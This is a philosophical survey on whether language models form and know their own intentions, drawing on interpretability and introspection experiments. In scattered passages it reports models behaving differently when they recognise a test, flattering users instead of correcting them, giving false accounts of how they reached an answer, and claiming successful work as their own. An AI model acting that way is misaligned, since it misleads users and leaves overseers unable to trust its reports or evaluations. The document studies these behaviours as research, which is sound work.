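On this view, an intention doesn't require internal foresight. Gemma-2-2B finished the carrot couplet with "habit" and showed no sign of planning it, but if it rhymed reliably across many poems, an interpretationist could say it intended to rhyme. Lederman and Mahowald point out that ancient people correctly ascribed intentions to one another while being wrong about how bodies work, and that aliens with quite different insides could have intentions too.

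Foresight isn't sufficient either. Suppose a network has a state that steers one line towards "rabbit", but is otherwise so erratic that no set of beliefs and desires makes sense of what it writes. That state would not be an intention, even if researchers could clearly see it working. An interpretationist can still treat foresight as evidence of intention, because a model that prepares for its rhyme will probably cope better with openings nobody has tried yet.

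### Are models stable enough to have aims?

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have the stable dispositions to act that interpretationism requires. They don't think it matters that most models produce only text. So much human activity now takes place in text that we wouldn't deny beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing.

Some of their evidence comes from Mei and colleagues, who had ChatGPT play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The version based on GPT-3 offered more if it had previously been the one receiving offers. That could be strategy, but the earlier exchange might also have made generous-sounding text more likely, and GPT-4's offers didn't change. Coding agents are better evidence. They divide a job into parts, write code, run tests and revise the code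 when a test fails, so an observer who knows what the user asked for and which test has just failed can often predict what the agent will do next.

Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The agent's goal comes from the user, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and, as Raphaël Millière has argued, training produces habits that vary with the prompt rather than a settled ordering of goals. As with GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, the fact that someone else set the goal isn't a serious obstacle. Habits that vary with the prompt matter more, because they make an agent's behaviour hard to predict from any one set of desires.

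Inconsistent behaviour is a serious problem for ascribing intentions to a language model. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that slightly rewording a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess with you today doesn't share the goal of yesterday's agent, which was writing poetry. Another is that the model has a single goal in every session, such as pleasing the user, and is inconsistent because it says things it doesn't believe.

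The second reply may have the same problem as the apple example. Almost any answer could count as an attempt to please somebody, so testing the hypothesis requires an independent way to tell what would please this user. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest measuring how much a model's strategy in games changes with the prompt, and for now they regard the question as open.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask which desires an interpretationist should ascribe to ChatGPT. The training objective doesn't settle this, because "it wants to predict the next word" fits whatever the model writes and so doesn't help anyone anticipate it. "It wants to help the user" predicts that the model will ask for a missing file and fix the bug it was asked to fix. To tell wanting to help from wanting to please, we need cases where the two would lead to different behaviour. If a user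 is proud of a proof with a mistake in it, for example, a model that wants to help would point out the mistake, while one that wants to please would praise the proof. If the same model did either, depending on how the user phrased the request, neither desire would explain its behaviour very well.

### Taking the ascriptions literally

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think much of this caution is unnecessary. They start from what they regard as simple observation: when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions. Anything that acts has intentions that shape its actions, and anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

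Cappelen and Dever avoid relying on any theory of mind, so their argument doesn't depend on interpretationism. They claim only that actions are strong evidence of intentions, not that it is impossible to act without them. They also deny that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say that ChatGPT answers questions. Someone who says at two minutes to three that it is three o'clock will back down if pressed, but Cappelen and Dever deny that talk about ChatGPT works like this.

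The weak point in the argument is the move from answering to acting. ChatGPT obviously answers questions in the sense that the right words appear when we ask, but so does a recorded timetable line, which doesn't act. The argument needs a richer sense of answering, which Frankish (2024) brings out in *What are large language models doing* by noting that people converse for reasons. The sceptic doubts that ChatGPT answers in this richer sense, and it is less clear that we can simply observe whether it does.

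Cappelen and Dever can point out that we observe intentions in other people without a theory of the brain. They add that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with current models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises two objections. Models can become less accurate in long conversations, and even a consistent model might only be better at producing the illusion. The first objection will weaken if models improve. The second requires evidence beyond sustained, sensible conversation, and those who make it need to say what that evidence would be.

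If the argument works, it supports the claim that the model intended to write the couplet the user asked for, since that is the action we observe. But we can't tell by reading the poem whether the model also intended, six words in advance, to end on "rabbit".

Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside the network would help. Researchers who work out which picture most activates a unit in an image classifier may see a dog's snout in it and conclude that the classifier recognises dogs by their snouts. But the picture is just an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label "snout". The same objection applies to the label "rabbit". Steering supports that label better than a picture could, because injecting the pattern produced lines about a rabbit or a hare. It still doesn't settle what makes the pattern *about* rabbits.

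### Behaviour as a check on what is inside

Friedman and Duede take a more moderate position. They think studying a network's internals can be useful, but only if researchers interpret what they find in light of behaviour across many contexts.

They illustrate this with Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Both states guide what she says in court, so a probe trained on her courtroom performance might not tell them apart. We would have to see what she does when the stakes change, for instance whether she leaves her children with the client.

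Their main comparison is with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's nervous systems by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly came from other fish communicating, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

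Friedman and Duede also reply to the worry that a model can't be committed to "rabbit" if "habit" influences the line as well. People often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available, as when they book a refundable ticket. A model may likewise have settled on one option even if a second influences the line. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to see what the model does when the first option becomes unavailable halfway through the line.

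Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the conversation it retains. The replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack, which varied the facts and instructions in the model's summary, show how informative such variation can be.

But behaviour isn't always the better guide. As Friedman and Duede acknowledge, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. More tests of the same kind won't show what the model would do when it doesn't think it is being tested, so we may need internal evidence to interpret its behaviour.

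### The lookup table

The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to, say, an hour long. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but all the intelligence would belong to the programmers who wrote the conversations. If behaviour were all that mattered, the machine would have beliefs and intentions, and Block thinks it plainly doesn't.

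Nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible conversations of 1,000 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹,

while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Only a tiny fraction of those sequences would be sensible, but still far too many to store. An interpretationist can therefore say that any real system that converses this well must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. Block can reply that his point was about what intelligence is, and that an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition.

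Lederman and Mahowald discuss a more modest case, in which ELIZA fools someone for an hour. They say it still wouldn't have beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than ascribing beliefs to it does. This argument doesn't apply to Block's machine, which makes no such mistakes within its hour. A consistent interpretationist has to either accept that Block's machine has intentions or allow that some facts about how a system works internally can disqualify it from having them.

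The planning experiments help an interpretationist who makes that concession. When researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or injected that of "green", the model often wrote a new line to fit. Haiku evidently composes lines from parts that it can recombine. Block's machine has no part that stands for "rabbit" and contributes to many different lines, and erasing one of its stored conversations would leave a gap without producing a new couplet. This difference doesn't refute Block, but it means that his example gives no reason to deny intentions to Haiku.

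Goldstein and Levinstein give further evidence against the idea that models merely retrieve memorised text. Researchers trained a model on Othello games but left out those that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model did just as well on games that began with that move. In another experiment, a small network learning a form of arithmetic first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. It later learned a general method and discarded what it had memorised.

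Some possible mechanisms also fall between a lookup table and a plan. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a later analysis in which the Othello model seemed to choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. A model that wrote poetry using such rules might rhyme very well and still have nothing we would want to call an aim. Retrieval also remains a possible explanation for particular outputs, such as Claude Opus 4.6's version of the carrot couplet.

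### The network, the conversation or the character

So far "the model" has meant several things. It could mean the trained network, which may be running millions of conversations at once. It could mean a single conversation, in which the network keeps adding to the same text. Or it could mean the character that the text portrays, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, shows why the network may be a poor candidate for having intentions. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author: those who believe a set of statements A, those who believe a different set B, and those who believe everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without author labels. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% were consistent with an A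 author and 33% with a B author, while the rest fitted only the third kind. A simple probe of the model's state halfway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's initial state to the average for A articles, 89% of the statements it produced were A statements.

The network as a whole has no coherent view of this small world, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next, but within an article it often writes as a consistent author would. Andreas argues that real language models also infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author, and that these inferred states shape what comes next much as an author's own intentions would.

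On this account, the "rabbit" state might represent an imagined poet's intention without being the model's own, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer intends without intending to murder anyone. But the novelist has purposes of her own, such as finishing the chapter, which explain why she is imagining the murderer. If a network has no comparable purposes, it is less clear that the "rabbit" state would be anyone's intention but the poet's.

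Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe chatbots in similar terms in *Role play with large language models* (2023), with the game of twenty questions as one example. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the same answers. The character claimed to have an object in mind from the start, but nothing in the conversation had settled which one. The couplet differs somewhat, because the model had a state favouring particular words before it wrote them.

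Whether a chatbot intends something can depend on whether we mean the character or the system playing it. Suppose a father asks a chatbot to play chess with his six-year-old daughter as Boris, a boastful grandmaster, and to make sure that she wins. Boris announces that he will crush her in ten moves, then leaves his queen where she can take it. Boris seems to intend to win, given what he says, but the system playing him seems to intend that he lose, given the father's request and the exposed queen.

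| Candidate | What it does | Does it intend to win? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Plays to win in some conversations, loses on purpose in this one and writes poems or code in most others | It has no stable aim either way |
| This conversation | Leaves a piece undefended whenever the girl falls behind | No, it intends to lose |
| Boris | Boasts, threatens and complains about his bad luck | Yes, but only within the story |

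For an interpretationist, the conversation is the best candidate for having the intention, because its aim explains both the boasts and the blunders, while Boris's aim explains only the boasts. If the father had left out the request to lose, the moves would have matched the boasts, and it would be much harder to tell the conversation's aim from the character's. Most conversations with an ordinary assistant are like that. Their effects are real even if we call them role play. If Boris could order chess sets online and ordered one, somebody would have to pay for it.

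Recent work also tends to favour the conversation as the unit for ascribing intentions. Friedman and Duede treat it as the environment in which a model's behaviour should be assessed, and Goldstein and Levinstein, in their first reply to the problem of instability, treat each session as an agent. This fits the "rabbit" state, which exists only while the network is working on a particular poem. The network itself has at most a disposition to form such states.

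However, conversations are odd things to ascribe intentions to. A user can edit an earlier message and continue in two directions, after which one agent has apparently become two. Software can also condense a long conversation into a summary and restart from it, as in the replays of Mythos 5. Whether the intention survives then depends on what the summary preserves. People don't divide or restart in these ways, so how we ordinarily ascribe intentions gives little guidance.

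### Does a model mean anything by what it writes?

Intending to write a word is different from intending to tell somebody something. On an account that goes back to Paul Grice, a speaker who means something intends to affect her audience, for instance by giving them a belief, and intends this to happen partly because they recognise what she is trying to do. A poet could plan a rhyme in a private notebook without any such intention.

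Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without suitable intentions a model's words have no literal meaning. In their main example, a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose she believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to be saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what she said is still false, and conclude that her intention must fix what "bat" means here. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of sounds could have meant something else, and a speaker's intentions help determine which language she is speaking.

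These intentions needn't be conscious or explicit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so Sita has one if her thought about the animal explains why she spoke. But they deny that models have even implicit intentions. A model converts "bat" into the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, and it is trained only to predict the next token. They say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the missing token.

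The argument about "bat" is true only of the network's first step. Attention then brings in the earlier words, so "bat" can have different activations after a mention of a cave than after a mention of a baseball game. The claim about training leaves out reinforcement learning, in which there is no missing token to predict. The planning experiments found an internal representation that explains why a model wrote "rabbit", which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. They can still object that this representation may concern only the word and not the animal. The line about a "timid hare" counts somewhat against this objection, though a network could connect the two words just from how people use them.

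Lederman and Mahowald look for words whose meaning a model couldn't have inherited from its training text. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for someone, so if GPT-4 had that intention, it would explain how the name refers to him.

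A model's new name might refer to something because of somebody else's intentions rather than the model's own. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the intentions behind a model's design. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and that it would be strange if only the chatbot's new names referred to anything. They also argue that a name's reference can't depend on the intentions of the person who wrote the prompt, since a random process could have produced the same prompt. They take readers' intentions more seriously. But suppose a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, yet it wouldn't be an English word.

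Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, but that makes it harder to explain how readers can work out who the text is about and check whether the details are right. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also think that models' outputs are meaningful, but they don't revise the notion of intention. They point out that what people say can differ from what they have in mind. Someone who says "left" when she means "right" has still said "left". If they are right, meaningful output is poor evidence of an intention to communicate, and Lederman and Mahowald's argument has to rest on the special case of new names.

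A sentence can be meaningful without being an assertion. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage hasn't asserted that there is a fire. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that only a speaker whom others can sanction can make assertions. People who make false claims risk losing trust and reputation, whereas, in words that Cappelen and Dever quote, "nothing is good or bad for" a language model. Cappelen and Dever reply that models have goals, and that people can thwart them. This reply assumes that models have goals, and even if they do, failing to reach a goal isn't obviously bad for whatever has it.

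Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), reads Butlin and Viebahn as denying that models can form intentions, and offers an argument that doesn't depend on this. He argues that communicating requires intentions about other people's mental states, that having those intentions requires understanding what mental states cause, and that models can't understand causes. The last step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that nobody can learn causes from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This could be because prayer brings rain, or because droughts lead people to pray and tend to end in rain. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

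Tiehen could therefore accept that Haiku intended to write "rabbit" and still deny that it intended to tell anyone anything. But his premise is doubtful for current models, because a model in reinforcement learning doesn't only observe correlations. It produces an answer and training changes it in response to the result, which is closer to praying on randomly chosen days and seeing whether it rains. Ward and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that supports the same doubt. If a system's choices remain nearly optimal when someone intervenes on its environment, the system must encode an approximate causal model of that environment. Experiments would have to show whether any language model adapts that well to other people's beliefs. Tiehen acknowledges that models do fairly well on standard tests of reasoning about other minds, but he thinks they do so by a different mechanism from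 ours.

In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne look for a middle position because they find strong arguments both for and against chatbot assertion. They reject the suggestions that chatbots assert things only on other people's behalf or only within a fiction. Instead, they compare chatbots to a young child who says "doggy gone" before she can understand what it means to vouch for a claim or be blamed for a false one. They call this *proto-assertion* and think chatbots do something similar. The comparison is limited, because we expect the child to become a speaker who can stand by what she says, and nothing guarantees that a chatbot will.

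## Knowing what one intends

Adults can usually say what they are doing and why without watching themselves to find out. On Anscombe's account, this knowledge is part of acting intentionally. A language model could therefore settle on a rhyme and aim for it without intending it, if it didn't know what it was doing.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe uses the question "Why?" to pick out both intentional actions and expressions of intention. An action is intentional if the question applies to it, even if the agent has no reason for acting. Someone who is doodling may answer "No particular reason", but the question still applies to her, just as "How many children do you have?" applies to someone who has none.

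The question doesn't apply if the agent didn't know she was doing the thing. Kneer gives the example of tapping one's foot without being aware of it. It also doesn't apply if she found out only by observation, like a walker who looks back and sees that she is leaving muddy footprints.

An agent can know what he is doing under one description but not under another. In one of Anscombe's examples, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's, so he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. A model might likewise know that it was writing a couplet without knowing that it was writing towards "rabbit". The couplet would then be intentional, and the state at the line break would just be part of how the model produced it, as small muscle adjustments are part of sawing.

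Xu separates three claims in this account. Someone acting intentionally knows what she is doing, she knows it without observation, and her knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". The third claim, whose wording Anscombe took from Thomas Aquinas, is the hardest to interpret.

### Knowledge that causes what it knows

Most knowledge depends on its object. I know that it is raining because it is raining. In *practical knowledge*, Anscombe's term for an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, the object depends on the knowledge. Anscombe imagines someone directing the construction of a building only by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. He knows what is going up because he decided what should go up. If the builders misread an order, the mistake is in the building, just as the shopper's mistake was in the basket rather than on the list.

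In that case, though, he no longer knows what they are building. John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes, insists that an intention contains knowledge only if what the agent says is happening really is happening. Practical knowledge therefore requires both a plan that guides the action and an action that goes according to plan.

On a common reading, knowing what one is doing also helps make the action what it is, as well as causing it. Suppose a man's hand traces his signature on a contract while he is daydreaming. He hasn't signed the contract, because he didn't understand what he was doing as signing. If he had, the same movement would have been an act of signing.

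Anscombe accepts that people look at what they are doing. Someone writing on a blackboard uses her eyes to keep the words straight, but with her eyes shut she would still know what she was writing. Likewise, a language model that reads its own output may still have intentions, as long as reading isn't its only way of knowing what it is writing. Xu argues against Anscombe on the role of observation.

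### The carbon copier

Donald Davidson gave the best-known counterexample to the first of the three claims, that acting intentionally entails knowing what one is doing. A man is writing on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, pressing hard to try to make ten legible copies. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson thinks, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing it. According to Kneer, philosophers almost universally reject the claim, mainly because of this example. Frey (2023) names Michael Thompson, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya among those who still accept some version of it.

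Thompson replies that making ten copies takes time, and someone can be in the middle of making them before any particular attempt has worked. Normally, a man who found the tenth sheet blank would go over the words again or start a new stack. So he is making ten copies the whole time, and knows it, even if he doubts that his first attempt has worked.

The reply works less well if the man has only one attempt and can't check the result. Thompson's defenders can compare the man to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and say that all he does intentionally is press hard. But pressing hard is a sensible way to make copies and explains his success, whereas nothing the ticket-holder does explains why her number comes up. Setiya's weaker condition handles this case better, because it is enough that the man makes the copies *by* doing something else that he knows he is doing, namely pressing hard.

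So it would be too strict to require a model to be sure that its line will end in "rabbit". A model that was trying to rhyme and might fail would be in the copier's position. But even the copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and why, and we can ask whether a model knows anything comparable.

### Explaining a sum

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which contained the carrot couplet, also traced how the model added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had done this. They suggested that the model had learned to explain addition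 from explanations people wrote, but had needed to work out for itself how to add.

This alone doesn't show that the model didn't know what it was doing. People don't know how their brains retrieve the answer to 2 + 2 either, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Anscombe's claim is about what someone is intentionally doing, not the processes that make it possible.

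But people carry the 1 intentionally when they add on paper, so Haiku's account claimed steps that the model hadn't taken. Somebody who had simply seen the answer could have said so. The account did correctly describe the task as adding 36 and 59, but that description could have come from the prompt.

Models' accounts of their own habits may be just as generic. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine kinds of test, such as whether they gave in to pushback, and asked the models to predict the results. The models' predictions were just as good when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when they were asked about themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking in the first person mainly made the answers more flattering. This is a reason not to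 take a model's word for what it intends, although predicting how one tends to behave isn't practical knowledge, since a person can be a poor judge of her own habits and still know what she is writing now.

### Putting a word in a model's mouth

A better test has to separate what a model intended from what it could work out by reading the conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) does this by changing the model's activations and leaving the text alone.

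Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and told them to say immediately what word it made them think of. Lindsey then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if the model had said it (a technique called *prefill*), and asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

Next, Lindsey repeated the conversation but added a pattern for "bread" to the activations while the model processed the original sentence. This time the model often answered that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model retracted it.

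To make the pattern, Lindsey recorded the activations as the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether each answer accepted or disowned the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the conditions compared as follows:

| Pattern added | Effect on the model's answer | Purpose of the condition |
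|---|---|---|
| None | It typically disowns the word | Shows what the model normally does |
| The inserted word, while the model reads the sentence | It disowns the word significantly less often | The main test |
| A different word, while the model reads the sentence | It disowns the word more often than in the main test | Checks that just any disturbance isn't enough |
| The inserted word, but only during the later question | No similar reduction | Checks that the pattern has to come before the answer |

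Of the nine Claude models in the study, the two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The effect was strongest when Lindsey added the pattern slightly more than halfway through the network's layers.

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed any. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time, which is the paper's best-known figure. None of Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the thought from its own words. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely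 to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey concludes that the models have some introspective awareness but that it is "highly unreliable", which seems right given how often they failed.

### Noticing that something is wrong

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the second experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. They named the right concept much less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", regardless of the concept injected. The models could apparently tell that something was unusual without being able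 to identify it.

The injections also made Qwen say yes to some absurd questions. At one of the settings where it did well, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the researchers think the effect is real at some layers. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. The blog post *Introspection or entropy* attributes changes in the yes-or-no answers of 14 open models to how confident the models were before the injection.

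Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting one. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection could work in AI raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

*Privileged access* means knowing one's own state in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. Other people have to infer from my behaviour that I am hungry, but I don't. The same paper describes a model that seemed to know its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. Song and colleagues found that the model was inferring the temperature from the style of the text it had just written, which any reader could have done.

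Injections avoid that problem because they leave the text unchanged. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large would have privileged access too. They think introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own states *as* its states. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations directly. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models were detecting general oddness rather than a change to their own activations.

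*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model could pass some tests of introspection without any general ability to examine itself. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences and had to say which one the researchers had disturbed in its activations. After full pretraining, it was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple linear probe could find the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time very early in training, when the model was still guessing. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, which a model could learn to report.

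These criticisms apply less directly to the "bread" experiment, in which the injection makes the model *stop* reporting that something is wrong, but that experiment has a different weakness. A pattern for "bread" injected on the words of the sentence might make the sentence itself seem to be about bread. The model could then infer from the sentence that "bread" was a natural thing to say, without using any record of what it had been about to say. Lindsey considers this kind of explanation and notes that the model could draw on anything from the raw text to a finished prediction, so intermediate explanations are also possible.

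### Remembering a plan

Suppose the model does consult a record of its earlier intention. Its claim in the "bread" experiment to have meant the word was still false, because Lindsey chose the word and the injected pattern did nothing to produce it. By McDowell's condition, the model had no practical knowledge. This isn't decisive, since an experimenter who could plant false memories could fool a person in the same way. But it shows that the model's answer depends on whether a word on the page matches a state from before the word appeared. Making this comparison to find out what one meant is a lot like observing oneself, or like checking one's diary to see whether one had planned to be in Leeds today.

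Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied when the comparison happens. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sometimes wrote the start of its answer themselves, naming a specific food such as haggis. The model then had to say whether its answer had been prefilled. It reliably noticed short prefills in five of the eight topics they tried.

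The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the request with those from a request to describe haggis, and the model stopped reporting the prefill. When they made the same replacement after an answer the model had chosen freely, they could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subjects. The replacement worked even if the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before the model began to assess it. So the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs to report the result.

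The stored state may not be an intention. Activations from a request to describe haggis also carry the information that somebody asked about haggis, so the model may have been checking its answer against the request. But such a check can't explain how the model noticed the prefills in the first place, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. To notice them, the model needed some information about what it would have said itself.

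Another process does operate while the model is writing. When a prefill led the model away from the topic it would have chosen, the model became less certain about each following word, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities. An internal signal for how surprising the latest word was seems to be part of the cause, since strengthening that signal made the model's predictions less certain. Prefills had the opposite effect in a version of the model that had only been pretrained.

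Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the model's reports don't depend on this surprise signal. When they replaced only the part of the activations related to surprise or entropy, the model's answer stayed the same, but replacing only the rest changed it completely. This is a serious problem by Anscombe's standard, because the knowledge that lets an agent answer "What are you doing?" should be the same knowledge that guides what she does. In this model, one mechanism affects the writing and a different one produces the answer.

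*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5. These models often returned to their usual answer without saying that someone else had written the opening. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether they disowned the text, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they departed from it. Some were also more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded.

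According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models became good at making a decision long before they could accurately report how they made it, and the ability to report then appeared suddenly. This order suggests that the models didn't need to know how they made the decision in order to make it well. A model might still come to use such knowledge later, as a pianist may learn to describe a passage she has long been able to play and then play it differently.

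### A test while the model is writing

To look for practical knowledge, researchers would need to study a model in the middle of an act. They could let it start the second line of an unpublished couplet, then change one word so that the line no longer leads to the planned rhyme. The model would be free to cross out and rewrite. From that point, they would run two copies, letting one continue and interrupting the other to ask whether the last word on the page was the one it meant, and what it was trying to do.

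They would then look for the internal state on which the second copy's answers depend, and make the same change to that state in the first copy, which nobody has questioned. There are three results to look for:

- If the first copy now writes towards the changed aim, and repairs the line to suit it, the same state supports the model's answers and guides its writing. This is what Anscombe's account would lead us to expect.
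- If the second copy's answers change but the first copy's line doesn't, the answers come from a record that has no influence on the writing.
- If no state affects both, but some other state redirects the line, the model is following an aim that it can't report.

A model asked which word it intends might name "rabbit" only because the word is already active, just as a person with a tune in her head might hum it when asked what she is thinking about. Asking whether a different last word was a mistake helps because the model can't answer by just naming the active word. A couplet that the *user* is writing would serve as a control. Changing the model's state in that case should affect what it expects the user to write, without making it claim the aim as its own.

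*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a simpler version with small trained agents that send each other signals and receive an echo of each signal they send. In one condition, the researchers changed the signal on its way out, so the echo accurately reported a wrong signal. In another, they let the right signal through and falsified the echo. The agents' corrective response increased by the same amount in both cases, and they corrected nothing without an echo. They were therefore comparing the echo with what they had intended to send, not with what they had actually sent.

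For a language model, the text on the page serves as the echo. An agent that checks its results relies on observation, but so does the person at the blackboard, and Anscombe can allow that. What matters is which one the agent treats as mistaken when its aim and the result differ. The small agents corrected the signal and kept the aim, as the shopper does when he puts back the margarine. But they couldn't say why they were doing it. A language model would have to make the same kind of correction and also say why.

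### Does an intention have to be conscious?

Some philosophers would say that even a perfect result in this experiment would not show intention. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle distinguishes states that are about something in their own right from things such as sentences and maps, which are about something only because people use them that way. He argues that only conscious states, and states that could become conscious, belong to the first group. An intention is about what the agent intends, so on this view a system that couldn't be conscious would have no intentions of its own.

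Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A woman may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, perhaps because she has never heard of H₂O. Her behaviour towards the glass could be the same either way, and Searle thinks that a description of her neurons wouldn't settle which she wants either. On his view, how things seem to her settles it. An unconscious desire can be for water and not for H₂O only because it could become a conscious desire for water. By the same reasoning, if nothing seems any way to a language model, there is no fact about whether its "rabbit" state concerns the word, the animal or the rhyme.

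Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality*, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold the related view that the basic kind of aboutness comes from what it is like to have an experience or a thought. Some of them allow that unconscious states can be about things in a secondary way, through their connections to conscious ones. If a model has no conscious states, its other states could be connected only to the minds of the people who use it. Keshet similarly concludes that a model's outputs have derived but not intrinsic intentionality.

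Lindsey suggests that the experiments might be evidence of *access consciousness*, which means that information is available for reasoning and report, but says that they don't directly address whether the models have any experiences.

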